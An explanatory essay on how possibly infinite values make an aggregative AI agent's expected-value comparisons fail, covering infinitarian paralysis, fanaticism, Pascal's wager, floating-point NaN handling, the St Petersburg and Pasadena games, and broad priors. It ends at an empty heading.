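# Infinite value and decision paralysis in an AI's expected-value calculations

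## How an expected-value agent chooses, and where infinite values come from

Expected value is the standard measure for choosing under uncertainty. An agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and chooses the act with the highest sum. This works when every value is finite. Once the agent gives any nonzero probability to an outcome of infinite value, it may no longer be able to rank acts by their sums. An agent whose goal covers the whole world has reason to give such outcomes some probability, because the world may be infinite. Philosophers have mostly studied the problem in ethics, where utilitarianism and related theories add up the good and the bad in the universe. An AI system whose goal added up value in this way would face the same problem.

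### The parts of the agent

Such an agent has three working parts. A theory of value, or axiology, fixes which worlds are better than which, and by how much. Credences are the probabilities the agent gives to hypotheses; the set it holds before any evidence is its prior. A decision rule turns values and credences into a choice. Under the standard rule the agent picks the act *a* with the highest expected value,

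EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the agent's credence that *o* will come about if it does *a*, and V(o) is the value of *o*.

Suppose an agent looks after a health budget and values each life saved at 1. It can fund a clinic, which will certainly save 10 lives, or a vaccine trial, which will save 50 lives if the vaccine works and none if it fails. The agent's credence that the vaccine works is 0.3. Then

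EV(clinic) = 1 × 10 = 10

EV(trial) = 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 0 = 15

and the agent funds the trial. A change to any one part can reverse this. With a credence of only 0.1 in the vaccine, the trial is worth 5. If the theory of value counts the clinic's patients double because they are the worst off, the clinic is worth 20. And a cautious decision rule that compares only the worst outcomes favours the clinic, 10 against 0, with no change in values or credences.

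Comparing only the lives saved is a shortcut, though. An aggregative goal values a whole world by adding up the values of its parts, so the total should also include everyone else. If the rest of the world has value W, the clinic's total is W + 10 and the trial's is W + 15. The shortcut works for any finite W, because W cancels when the totals are compared. But if W is infinite, both totals are infinite and the difference of 5 disappears.

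*Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2022) breaks the standard view into three principles. Under additivity, the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the values at its locations, where a location is whatever carries value, whether a person, a stage of a life, or a position in space and time. Impartiality gives every location the same weight, regardless of where it is or how it relates to the agent. Under risk neutrality, a risky option is worth exactly its expected value. The first two principles are part of the theory of value, and the third is part of the decision rule.

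In *Infinite Ethics*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) divides the theory of value into three rules. A value rule specifies what has value and how much, a domain rule sets the region to add over, and an aggregation rule gives the method of adding. A separate selection rule serves as the decision rule. By default, the domain is the entire cosmos, values are added by ordinary arithmetic for finite and infinite quantities, and the selection rule is to maximise expected value. This division is useful because someone trying to repair the framework can change each rule separately.

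### The question in AI design

Chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), a book about machines that would far exceed people in general intelligence, lists four components that the makers of such a machine would have to settle. Goal content is the AI's objective and how the AI should interpret it. Decision theory is the rule for choosing. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it would bring about, while under evidential decision theory, the agent judges it by what it would be evidence for. Epistemology covers the AI's prior and its other basic assumptions about the world. Ratification concerns whether people should review the AI's plans before it carries them out, so it is a check on the output of the calculation rather than part of the calculation.

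Infinity comes up twice in the list. Under decision theory, Bostrom remarks that the details could matter where the AI faces finite probabilities of infinite payoffs, or tiny probabilities of enormous finite ones. Under epistemology, the example is an AI whose prior gives zero probability to an infinite universe. No astronomical evidence could raise that probability, so the AI might choose foolishly. An endnote cites *Infinite Ethics* for the analysis of infinite utilities. The chapter neither derives the failure nor offers a treatment designed for it, so it supports only the modest claim that infinite value is one of the things a choice of decision theory or prior can get wrong.

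Bostrom considers a bad decision theory harder to recover from than a bad prior. A wide range of priors should lead to much the same beliefs once a capable system has enough evidence, provided that none is so extreme that it blocks learning. But an agent that starts with a bad decision theory may see no reason to switch. In another endnote, Bostrom cautions that goal, decision theory and epistemology may not separate neatly in a real system. They do not in today's language models, which developers train on data and feedback without writing in a formula for expected value. The three-part agent is an idealisation, and conclusions about it apply to an actual system only to the extent that the system chooses as such an agent would.

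### Two ways for infinity to enter

Under an *infinite-world* hypothesis, total value is infinite whatever the agent does, which could make all acts equal in expected value. In the health example, W is infinite whether the agent chooses the clinic or the trial. Under an *infinite-payoff* hypothesis, the infinite value depends on what the agent does, and it could outweigh everything else at stake. For example, funding the trial might raise the chance of a civilisation that lasts forever.

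Bostrom calls a world *canonically infinite* if, for some fixed finite amount ε greater than zero, infinitely many of its parts have a value of at least ε and infinitely many have a value of −ε or lower. The definition needs a fixed amount because infinitely many good things can add up to a finite good if they shrink fast enough. For example, 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on comes to 2. If infinitely many good parts are each worth at least ε, the good parts must sum to infinity. The bad parts sum to minus infinity for the same reason, so the world as a whole has no defined net total.

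The simplest way for such a world to exist is for space to be infinite. If space goes on forever with roughly the same contents everywhere, it holds infinitely many planets. Each has some chance, however small, of producing intelligent life, so Bostrom argues that, with probability one, there are infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy people. This conclusion also requires that the chances don't shrink towards zero from one planet to the next and that the planets develop more or less independently.

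Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, reach the same result from the theory of inflation, which says that the early universe expanded extremely fast. An unstable, high-energy state called the "false vacuum" drives the expansion, and inflation ends wherever that state decays into ordinary vacuum. The decay happens by chance, at different times in different places. In practically all models the remaining false vacuum grows faster than it decays, so inflation never ends everywhere. It leaves behind "island universes" like ours. An observer inside one, who counts time from the local end of inflation, finds space infinitely large at each moment, even if the whole spacetime has a finite volume when divided into moments in some other way. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin also argue from quantum mechanics that only finitely many distinguishable histories can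 unfold in a finite region over a finite time. With infinitely many such regions, every history that physics allows, good or terrible, happens infinitely often with probability one.

Infinite time, like infinite space, could give rise to infinite value. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that on at least some versions of the dominant cosmological model, the universe lasts forever in a state where random fluctuations can still, very rarely, produce life. They also call the inflationary picture influential but disputed. The "many worlds" reading of quantum mechanics is a weaker candidate. Bostrom doubts that it supplies the relevant kind of infinity, because the number of branches may be an artefact of the formalism, and because each branch should plausibly count in proportion to a weight, with the weights summing to one.

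Infinite-payoff hypotheses are more speculative and come from more varied sources. The oldest is the religious idea of an afterlife of endless happiness or torment that depends on what a person does now. A similar secular idea is that our world is a simulation whose operator could reward or punish its inhabitants without limit. Bostrom cites the physicists Freeman Dyson, Frank Tipler and Andrei Linde for scenarios in which life or computation might go on forever. In 1979, Dyson proposed that life in an ever-expanding universe could slow its thinking as its surroundings cooled, and so have an unlimited number of thoughts on a limited supply of energy.

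Later evidence has made some of these scenarios harder to believe. The expansion of the universe seems to be accelerating, and Bostrom notes that if this continues, we may within a few billion years permanently lose contact with all but a rather small finite part of the cosmos. This justifies a low credence in those scenarios, but hardly a credence of exactly zero, given how often theories in fundamental physics have changed, and any credence above zero puts an infinite term in the sum. For ordinary choices, Tarsney and Wilkinson think it a good approximation that we can predictably affect only a finite part of the universe. Predictable infinite effects, if there are any, almost certainly lie in the far future.

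### Whether space is infinite

Cosmologists usually approach the size of space through its curvature, measured by the number Ω_K. In the simplest models, a closed universe (Ω_K below zero) curves back on itself like the surface of a ball and has a finite volume, while a flat universe (Ω_K equal to zero) or an open one (Ω_K above zero) is infinite. In 2011, Bostrom thought the data favoured a flat or open universe, and therefore an infinite one if its overall shape is the simplest possible.

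Measurements from 2025 and 2026 have not settled the sign of Ω_K. Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, compared the distances of supernovae (exploding stars) with the expansion history traced by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a large galaxy survey. Three supernova catalogues gave Ω_K of about 0.22, 0.33 and 0.26, each roughly two standard deviations from flat and on the open side. These results are not independent, because they share the same DESI data. When the team left out the nearer supernovae, the preference for an open universe weakened and one estimate turned slightly negative. Turner and colleagues call the hints inconclusive and note that 2018 data from the Planck satellite, which mapped the radiation left over from the early universe, had hinted at a closed universe instead.

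Other analyses find a universe closer to flat. *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025) reports that DESI data alone are fully consistent with a flat universe, while the early-universe radiation alone gives an Ω_K of about −0.009, with an uncertainty of about 0.006. Values as large as those of Turner and colleagues fit poorly with these results, although the methods rest on different assumptions about how the universe expanded. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) also finds that DESI data alone agree with flatness, but adding the early-universe radiation moves the estimate to the open side of flat by about 2.4 standard deviations. Discrepancies of this size have often faded as data improved.

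Even a perfect measurement of curvature might not tell us whether space is infinite. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call it a long-standing misconception that curvature decides this. Curvature is a local property, and whether space is infinite also depends on its topology, the way it connects up as a whole. In some video games, a ship that leaves the screen on the right comes back on the left. The screen is flat everywhere but still finite, and a three-dimensional space can have the same structure. Flat geometry allows 18 topologies and open geometry allows infinitely many, and both include finite spaces. Curvature would settle the question only if the geometry were closed, which would make space finite, and only if the curvature in our region holds everywhere else.

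Astronomers can look for a finite topology because light that has travelled around such a universe would leave repeated patterns in the sky. Three decades of searches have found no definitive evidence of one. But Copi and colleagues stress that the searches exclude only some topologies, some sizes and some positions of the observer. A finite universe much larger than the part we can see might produce no patterns we could detect.

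A reasonable agent in late 2026 therefore has no basis for certainty about whether the universe is infinite. Bostrom's statement that it is "probably infinite" depends on an unconfirmed assumption about topology, but the argument requires only a credence above zero. Discovering that space is finite would not remove the problem, because a finite space that lasts forever could still hold infinitely many lives.

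### Why an aggregative goal is more exposed than a person

Infinite stakes entered decision theory through Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that a person who thinks there is any chance that God exists should live as a believer, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. In the notation above, p × ∞ = ∞ for any p greater than zero.

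A person has a simple way out. Bostrom observes that one can deny wanting heaven infinitely. If what is rational for us depends on our preferences, and most people on reflection turn the wager down, the natural conclusion is that most people do not place an infinite value on heaven. The argument is valid for somebody with an infinitely strong preference, and few people have one. (Bostrom grants that some theories of self-interest do not allow so easy an escape.)

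An agent with an aggregative goal lacks this freedom, because it must calculate a world's value by adding up the values of what the world contains. If each happy life has a positive value above some fixed minimum, then a world with infinitely many happy lives and no bad ones has infinite value. The agent can reject that result only by giving up the addition, and therefore the goal. The same problem arises for goals that aren't moral, such as maximizing the number of paperclips in the entire cosmos, since a universe in which every physically possible history occurs infinitely often already contains infinitely many paperclips.

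Changing what counts as valuable does not help much either. Whether the goal is pleasure, satisfied preferences, knowledge or virtue, a canonically infinite world of the kind cosmology suggests contains infinitely many instances of it. The problem therefore also affects theories other than classical utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that leads to the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. Average utilitarianism replaces the total with the mean, but giving one person 10 extra units in a population of N raises the mean by only 10/N, which approaches zero as N grows without limit. Mixtures of total and average views have both problems. Priority views give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, but a finite benefit still doesn't change a weighted sum over infinitely many badly-off people.

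Bostrom extends the list to theories that rely only partly on adding up value. Many people think we should consider the total good our acts do, but also keep promises, look after our own children and never kill the innocent. In an infinite world, the part about total good gives no guidance, and whether the other duties can guide action sensibly on their own depends on the theory. G. E. Moore's view, that value belongs to "organic unities" whose worth can differ from the sum of their parts, is also vulnerable. If the unities are the size of societies or planets, there may be infinitely many of them. If the only unity is the universe, it is unclear that anyone could change its value by altering so small a part.

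The paralysis requires a value that adds up over the world and a rule that judges acts by their effect on that value. Theories that lack either one avoid it, as do goals with a narrow enough scope. For example, a health service that maximises the benefit to its own patients adds up value over a finite number of people, each of whom it can help or harm only to a limited degree. Bostrom includes cost-effectiveness analysis in health care among the uses of aggregation that infinite values do not affect within such limits.

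## How one infinite possibility breaks the comparison of acts

A choice between three acts is enough to show how the calculation fails. An agent with an aggregative goal has a credence of 0.9 that the world is finite and 0.1 that it is canonically infinite. It must choose one of the following:

- Act A adds 1,000 units of welfare.
- Act B does nothing.
- Act C destroys 1,000 units but adds a chance of 10⁻¹² (one in a trillion) of an infinite good.

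A unit is whatever the goal counts, such as a year of happy life. To keep the sums short, we assume everything else in the finite world adds up to 0. Any other finite amount would cancel, as W did in the health example.

The agent could easily compare the acts if the stakes were finite. Suppose the world were certainly finite and C's prize had a finite size N. Then A would be worth 1,000, B would be worth 0, and C would be worth −1,000 + 10⁻¹² × N. A prize of a billion units would raise C's value only to −999.999. C would overtake A only if N exceeded 2 × 10¹⁵ units. The size of the prize, its probability and the damage would all matter, and a small change in any of them would change the result only a little.

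### Arithmetic with infinite values

To use infinite values in the same formula, the agent needs a number system that contains them. The simplest is the extended real numbers, which are the ordinary numbers plus ∞ and −∞. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, sets out the rules. For any finite number x and any finite number p above zero,

x + ∞ = ∞

p × ∞ = ∞

∞ + ∞ = ∞

0 × ∞ = 0

and ∞ − ∞ is undefined. The first two rules mean that infinity absorbs any finite number the agent adds to it and any positive number the agent multiplies it by.

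∞ − ∞ is undefined because assigning it a value leads to a contradiction. If it were 0, then 1 + (∞ − ∞) would be 1. But moving the brackets gives (1 + ∞) − ∞, which is ∞ − ∞ again, and therefore 0.

Bostrom shows that the same problem arises when we add up the values of a world's parts. Suppose a world has infinitely many parts worth 1 each and infinitely many worth −1 each. If we add them in groups of two good parts and one bad, we get (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) + …. Every group is worth 1, so the total is ∞. If we add them in groups of one good part and two bad, every group is worth −1 and the total is −∞. Both sums include the same parts, and an impartial goal gives no reason to prefer one grouping over the other.

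### Three ways for the calculation to fail

In the test case as stated, the infinite world contains an infinite amount of good and an infinite amount of bad. The agent's sums are therefore

EV(A) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × (∞ − ∞)

EV(B) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (∞ − ∞)

EV(C) = 0.9 × (−1,000 + 10⁻¹² × ∞) + 0.1 × (∞ − ∞)

None of the acts changes the last term, because ∞ stays the same when A adds 1,000 units or C destroys 1,000. As Bostrom points out, a single undefined term makes the whole expectation undefined. None of the three acts therefore has an expected value, even though A still beats B by 900 units in the finite part of the sum.

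Keeping separate totals for good and bad, and never subtracting one from the other, doesn't help the agent compare acts, because every act has an infinite expected amount of both.

Now suppose that the infinite world contains infinitely many good parts and no bad ones. Every sum then has a value:

EV(A) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × ∞ = ∞

EV(B) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × ∞ = ∞

EV(C) = 0.9 × (−1,000 + 10⁻¹² × ∞) + 0.1 × ∞ = ∞

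All three acts tie. They would still tie if C offered no prize at all and simply destroyed 1,000 units for nothing.

Bostrom calls this predicament *infinitarian paralysis*, in which an aggregative theory ranks no available act above any other because the world may be infinite. The term covers both calculations, but acts worth ∞ are equally good, while acts with undefined values are neither equal nor unequal. Whether this difference matters depends on the decision rule. A rule that permits any act that no alternative beats permits all three acts in both cases. A rule that permits only acts at least as good as every alternative permits all three when they tie and none when their values are undefined.

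For the third failure, suppose the agent is certain that the world is finite unless C's gamble succeeds. Then

EV(A) = 1,000

EV(B) = 0

EV(C) = −1,000 + 10⁻¹² × ∞ = ∞

and C wins. It would still win if it destroyed a trillion units instead of a thousand, or if the chance of the prize were 10⁻¹⁰⁰. This is fanaticism: any chance of an infinite value, however small, outweighs every ordinary consideration. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should accept such verdicts.

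Chen and Rubio describe gambles in which infinite payoffs alone make expectations undefined, with no infinite world in the background. In *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020), one coin has a 0.9 chance of an infinite good and a 0.1 chance of an infinite evil, and another coin has these chances the other way round. Anyone would prefer the first coin, but both expectations contain ∞ − ∞. Act C is vulnerable to the same problem. If the agent has even a credence of 10⁻²⁰ that C will bring about an infinite evil, then

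EV(C) = −1,000 + 10⁻¹² × ∞ − 10⁻²⁰ × ∞

which is undefined, although the good is a hundred million times as likely as the evil. A still beats B, but the agent can't compare either of them with C.

A careful agent would probably give some credence to all of these hypotheses. It would then run into the first failure, because adding finite terms to an infinite one leaves it infinite, and an undefined term makes the sum undefined, whatever the other terms are.

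### Why a lower credence does not help

In an ordinary calculation, an agent can reduce the influence of a far-fetched hypothesis by giving it less credence, but here that has no effect. The 0.1 in the test case could be any number q above zero, even 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the comparison would still fail. If the infinite world is purely good, q × ∞ is still ∞ and the acts still tie. If it is canonically infinite, the expectations are still undefined.

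Only q = 0 removes the infinite world from the calculation. At q = 0, A is better than B by 1,000 units, but at q = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ the agent cannot rank A above B. Evidence for a finite universe therefore does not improve the agent's choices unless it lowers q to exactly zero. The cosmological evidence does not justify a q of zero, so the standard view fails in every situation we face.

### Pascal's wager when every act has a chance

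The calculation in which C wins has the same structure as Pascal's wager, with C in place of a religious life. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek, 2003) builds on earlier points by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff to argue that the wager is invalid. Even if we grant Pascal all his premises, it does not follow that we should wager for God.

A plan that only might lead someone to wager for God also has an infinite expectation, though Pascal assumed that only the wager itself does. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected value is ½ × ∞ plus something finite, which is again ∞. It would be just as high if the person wagered only if a die landed on six, or only if next week's lottery ticket won.

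Hájek then argues that everything we do is a gamble of this kind. A person who goes for a beer rather than think about religion may still end up believing in God, and so may a person who practises devil worship. If the probability of this is above zero for every act, then every act has infinite expected value. Hájek offers one general reason to think the probability is always above zero. On a common view of rationality, we should give probability zero only to contradictions, and eventually coming to believe in God isn't a contradiction. The argument doesn't depend on that view, since any other reason for a positive probability would also work.

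The test case works the same way. Suppose the world is otherwise certainly finite, but A has a chance of 10⁻²⁰ of leading to the infinite good by some unexpected route, and B has a chance of 10⁻³⁰. Then

EV(A) = 1,000 + 10⁻²⁰ × ∞ = ∞

EV(B) = 0 + 10⁻³⁰ × ∞ = ∞

and C no longer wins, even though it is a hundred million times as likely as A to bring about the infinite good. In this arithmetic, fanaticism turns into paralysis as soon as every act has some chance of the prize.

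An agent that takes C's prize seriously seems to have no grounds for giving the other acts zero chance of an infinite reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* gives an example of a source other than a god, "supreme pleasure machines" that provide infinite utility whatever a person believes.

Pascal's argument seems strong because the exact probability that God exists doesn't matter, so a sceptic gains nothing by calling it tiny. Hájek argues that the same feature ruins the argument, since the exact probability of ending up a believer doesn't matter either. If all acts have the same infinite expectation, practical reasoning is useless. Hájek takes this as a *reductio ad absurdum* (a refutation by absurd consequences) of using such infinite utilities in decision theory.

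In *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, Monton (2011) defends Pascal against the objection that letting a coin or a die decide whether to believe in God also has infinite expected value. Someone who plans to believe if they roll a six, and then rolls another number, is back where they started. Their plan no longer has infinite expected value, just as a lottery ticket is worth nothing after it has lost. If it was rational to roll once, it is rational to roll again. They should therefore expect to keep rolling until they get a six, so they might as well believe now.

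This is a good reply to deliberate lotteries, but Monton grants that it does not help if people can come to believe without trying. It doesn't help with acts A and B either, because their small chances of the infinite good don't depend on a die roll that the agent can repeat. Monton also describes a delaying strategy that the reply doesn't address. A plan to start believing in 50 years has infinite expected value now, as long as there is some chance of living that long. By the same reasoning, the agent in the test case could do nothing for 50 years and then choose C without losing any expected value.

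The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking these ties by choosing the act with the highest chance of the infinite prize. In the test case that act is C, so the rule ends the paralysis but makes the agent fanatical again.

### Why the ties are a mistake

The usual justification for maximising expected value doesn't apply when values are infinite, so the rule can't establish that two acts with equal infinite expected values are equally good. Bartha credits this objection to the philosopher Edward McClennen.

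The justification for maximising expected value comes from a theorem. If an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, we can assign finite numbers to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. An agent that maximises expected value in the extended real numbers violates several of these axioms, so the theorem does not justify its choices.

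Under the axiom usually called *independence*, replacing one prize in a gamble with a better one should improve the gamble, whatever its other possible outcomes. In the calculation with a purely good infinite world, suppose acts A and B each have the same 0.1 chance of infinite value. With the remaining 0.9 probability, A brings 1,000 units and B brings nothing. A should therefore be better, but the expected values tie because both are infinite.

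Another axiom requires an agent to prefer a higher chance of the better prize. This fails in the extended real numbers, where a 99.9999% chance of an infinite prize is worth the same as a 0.0001% chance. The *continuity* axiom fails as well. It requires that if one outcome lies between two others in value, some gamble on those two is as good as getting the middle one for certain. A gamble between ∞ and 0 is worth ∞ if the chance of the infinite prize is above zero and 0 otherwise, so no probability makes it as good as a certain outcome worth 1.

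The ties also violate *dominance*, the principle that one act is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every possible case and better in some. Chen and Rubio give the example of three coin tosses that all bring infinite value on heads. On tails, the first brings 10,000 units, the second brings nothing, and the third loses 10,000. The first is plainly the best and the third the worst, but all three have an expected value of ∞.

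Dominance is harder to give up than the axioms behind the theorem, because it only requires comparing the acts case by case, without any sums. If the infinite world is purely good, A does better than B in the finite case and no worse in the infinite one, so we should prefer A. With a canonically infinite world, the argument needs the further premise that A is no worse than B in the infinite case. We cannot establish this by comparing totals, because both are undefined, although it is hard to believe that adding 1,000 units of welfare makes an infinite world worse.

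Chen and Rubio conclude that the problem comes from the numbers, not from the idea of expected value. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) similarly attributes the problem to the extended real numbers, which contain only one positive infinity and so make all infinitely valuable things equal. All three use richer number systems, in which adding 1 to an infinite number makes it bigger.

### Indifference is not inaction

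Paralysis here means that the agent loses any reason to choose one act over another. Doing nothing is act B, which ranks no higher than A or C, so the agent has no reason to stop acting either. In *Infinities In Ethics*, steven0461 gives the example of saving the whales, where there will be infinitely many whales whether or not you save them. Bostrom points out that under classical utilitarianism in a canonically infinite world, ending world hunger and causing a famine are ethically equivalent, as are preventing and causing another holocaust. The main danger with a powerful agent is therefore that its goal would no longer rule out terrible acts, rather than that it would do nothing.

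A program that calculates expected values still has to return some answer. If the goal doesn't determine one, the answer will depend on how the programmer wrote the code. Most computers do such calculations in floating-point arithmetic, following a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2019). The standard's formats include infinities and a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which is the result of ∞ − ∞.

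According to GNU's *Infinity and NaN*, part of the manual for a widely used programming library, adding 2 to ∞ gives ∞, as in the extended real numbers. A calculation that involves NaN ("not a number") almost always gives NaN, and NaN is not equal to, greater than or less than anything, including itself. In Microsoft's *Not a Number (NAN) Items*, every test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than a number is false.

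A simple program can compare acts by going through a list of them and keeping track of the best one so far. It starts with the first act and switches to a later one only if the later act's expected value is greater.

| Expected values of A, B and C | Choice if the list runs A, B, C | Choice if the list runs C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| NaN, NaN, NaN | A | C |
| ∞, ∞, ∞ | A | C |
| 1,000, 0, NaN | A | C |
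| 1,000, 0, ∞ | C | C |

Unless C alone is worth ∞, the order of the list decides whether the program adds 1,000 units of welfare or destroys them. In one case, C might bring either an infinite good or an infinite evil, so only C's value is NaN. If the list then starts with C, the program never switches to A, because the test 1,000 > NaN is false.

The choice depends on how the code is written. If the program also switched when values were equal, a tie at infinity would go to the last act on the list instead of the first. In NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, the argmax function returns the position of the largest value, or of the first one if several tie. But in an example from NumPy's documentation, it returns the position of a NaN in a list that also contains 2, 3 and 4. If only C's value were NaN, argmax would return C's position wherever C stood on the list.

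An option with an undefined value can also disturb the ranking of the others. *On NaN comparison* (2023) gives a list of seven ordinary numbers and one NaN that Python's sorting function misorders, placing a 2 after a 6. An agent that ranked its options this way could place a worse act above a better one, even when both acts have ordinary values.

Setting the credence in an infinite world to zero may not fix the program either. Imperial College London's *Infinity and NaNs* explains that floating-point arithmetic treats calculations with infinity as limiting cases of ordinary ones. Zero times infinity has no single limit, so the result is NaN, whereas Bartha's rules give 0. The programmer would have to remove the infinite world from the sum.

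Programmers can have the program check for NaN and infinite values, and stop and ask a person to decide when it finds one. This is a sensible precaution, but it only detects the failure, and the person would still need some other way to compare the acts.

### Four tests for a repair

Bostrom proposes four tests for any attempt to repair an aggregative theory. The most basic is that the repair must end the paralysis in which all acts come out as equivalent. In the test case, it should at least rank A above B. It must also avoid fanaticism, meaning it should not favor C merely because C's prize is infinite.

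A repair should also stay close to the original theory. If it gives up too many of the ideas that draw people to aggregative theories, such as impartiality, it amounts to abandoning the theory.

Finally, the repair must not distort ordinary decisions. In Bostrom's example, a research council has to choose between funding two groups of physicists, one studying a theory on which the world is infinite and the other a theory on which it is finite. The first group has a slightly stronger proposal. But if the council ignores every possible world that contains infinite value, it leaves out the cases in which the first group is most likely to be right, so it funds the second group. The council avoids paralysis and fanaticism but makes a bad decision about an ordinary grant.

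These tests can be applied more or less strictly. Under the strictest standard, one sufficiently implausible verdict refutes a theory, even if the case is physically impossible. A more lenient standard considers only cases that are at least somewhat realistic, and allows some bad verdicts if the theory has other virtues, such as simplicity. The most lenient standard requires only that the theory normally avoid perverse advice in the cases we are most likely to meet. Bostrom argues that the unrepaired theory fails even this standard, but a repaired version that works only in realistic cases could still pass it.

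## Infinite expectations when every payoff is finite

Even an agent that is certain every world is finite can have infinite or undefined expected values. This happens when the value it assigns to outcomes has no upper limit and its credences in ever larger payoffs fall too slowly. An aggregative goal usually has no upper limit, because each extra happy life adds the same amount of value however many there are already.

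### The St Petersburg gamble

The oldest example is a gamble that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713. It takes its name from the St Petersburg journal in which his cousin Daniel discussed it in 1738. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that happens on toss *n*, the player wins 2ⁿ units. The player has a ½ chance of 2 units, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8 and so on, so the expected value is

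½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

The coin eventually lands heads with probability one, so the player wins a finite amount. Three times out of four, that amount is at most 4 units. But a player who maximises expected value should give up any finite amount to play a single game.

Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli both answered the St. Petersburg paradox by arguing that money matters less to people the more of it they have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, modern decision theorists find this answer too narrow, because the paradox returns if the bank raises each prize until it is worth 2ⁿ to the player. For an impartial aggregative goal, the answer fails even without larger prizes, since the millionth happy life counts as much as the first.

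Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers this game is lying, because no bank could cover the larger prizes. Hájek and Michael Smithson reply that any credence above zero that the offer is genuine still makes the expected value infinite, as it would with an infinite prize.

The test case shows how this affects an agent that has ruled out infinite worlds. Suppose act C still destroys 1,000 units, but its one-in-a-trillion chance is now a chance of founding a civilisation whose total welfare is 2ⁿ units with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Then

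EV(C) = −1,000 + 10⁻¹² × (1 + 1 + 1 + …) = ∞

Each term adds only 10⁻¹², so C does not overtake A until the agent has added more than 2 × 10¹⁵ terms. But the sum has infinitely many terms, so C's expected value is infinite and exceeds A's. If A and B also have some smaller chance of founding such a civilisation, all three acts have infinite expected value and tie, as they did when the prize itself was infinite.

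Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that the gamble has no fair price. If the bank ends the game after at most *n* tosses, the gamble is worth exactly *n*. The full game is better than that for every *n*, so it is worth more than any finite amount. But every prize it can pay is finite, so any outcome better than every finite amount is also better than the gamble. No outcome could therefore be exactly as good as the gamble. Ord gives it an infinite value in the hyperreal numbers, log₂ ω, but a sure outcome with that value would be better than every prize the game can pay, and so better than the gamble.

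### The Pasadena game

When some payoffs are losses, the agent may not even get an infinite answer. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game in 2004. It uses the same coin, but if the first head comes on toss *n*, the agent gains 2ⁿ/n if *n* is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n if *n* is even.

| First heads on toss | Probability | St Petersburg payoff | Probability × payoff | Pasadena payoff | Probability × payoff |
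|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 1 | 32/5 | 1/5 |

In the order of the tosses, the Pasadena terms add up to

1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + ⅕ − … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

If we take two gains for every loss, the same terms give

(1 + ⅓ − ½) + (⅕ + 1/7 − ¼) + … = 1.5 × ln 2 ≈ 1.04

We can reorder the terms to reach any total we like, or to make the total grow forever, because the gains alone sum to infinity and the losses alone sum to minus infinity. To reach 100, we add gains until the running total passes 100, then losses until it drops below 100, then gains again, and so on. We eventually use every term, and since the terms shrink towards zero, the total converges to 100.

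An agent that cares only about payoffs and their probabilities has no reason to add the terms in the order of the tosses, even if that order may look natural. A spinning wheel could offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities in no particular order. An agent's hypotheses about the world don't come in an order either. Some philosophers would add the terms by size of payoff, smallest first. This again gives ln 2 for the Pasadena game, but the St Petersburg sum is still infinite.

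The standard rule also fails at a much easier comparison. Adding one unit to every payoff in the Pasadena game clearly improves it, but the rule cannot rank the improved game higher because both versions have undefined expectations. *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations* defends an amended form of the philosopher Mark Colyvan's theory, which compares two gambles by the expected difference between their payoffs. The payoffs here differ by 1 in every outcome, so the theory ranks the improved game higher.

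### A prior that covers every computable world

Nobody is likely to offer an AI either game, but the AI may still encounter the same sums, because a broad enough set of hypotheses contains gambles of this kind.

The best-known broad prior is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It treats every hypothesis as a computer program that generates observations. If the shortest program that produces a hypothesis is *k* bits long, the hypothesis gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ᵏ, the chance of spelling out that program with *k* tosses of a fair coin. Simple hypotheses therefore get more weight than complicated ones, and no computable hypothesis gets zero, so the agent can eventually learn any computable pattern. Marcus Hutter built a theoretical agent called AIXI around this prior and describes it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. AIXI considers every computable environment,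 weights each one by the prior and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but theorists use it as a model of an ideal general learner.

The prior gives longer hypotheses less weight, but even a short program can describe an enormous world. Suppose one program describes a world with 10¹⁰ happy lives, and ten more bits turn the 10¹⁰ into 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. The weight falls by a factor of 1,024, but the number of lives grows from eleven digits to about ten billion digits. Another ten bits would repeat the step. For an agent that values each life equally, each longer hypothesis in this series therefore adds more to expected value than the one before.

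### De Blanc's theorems

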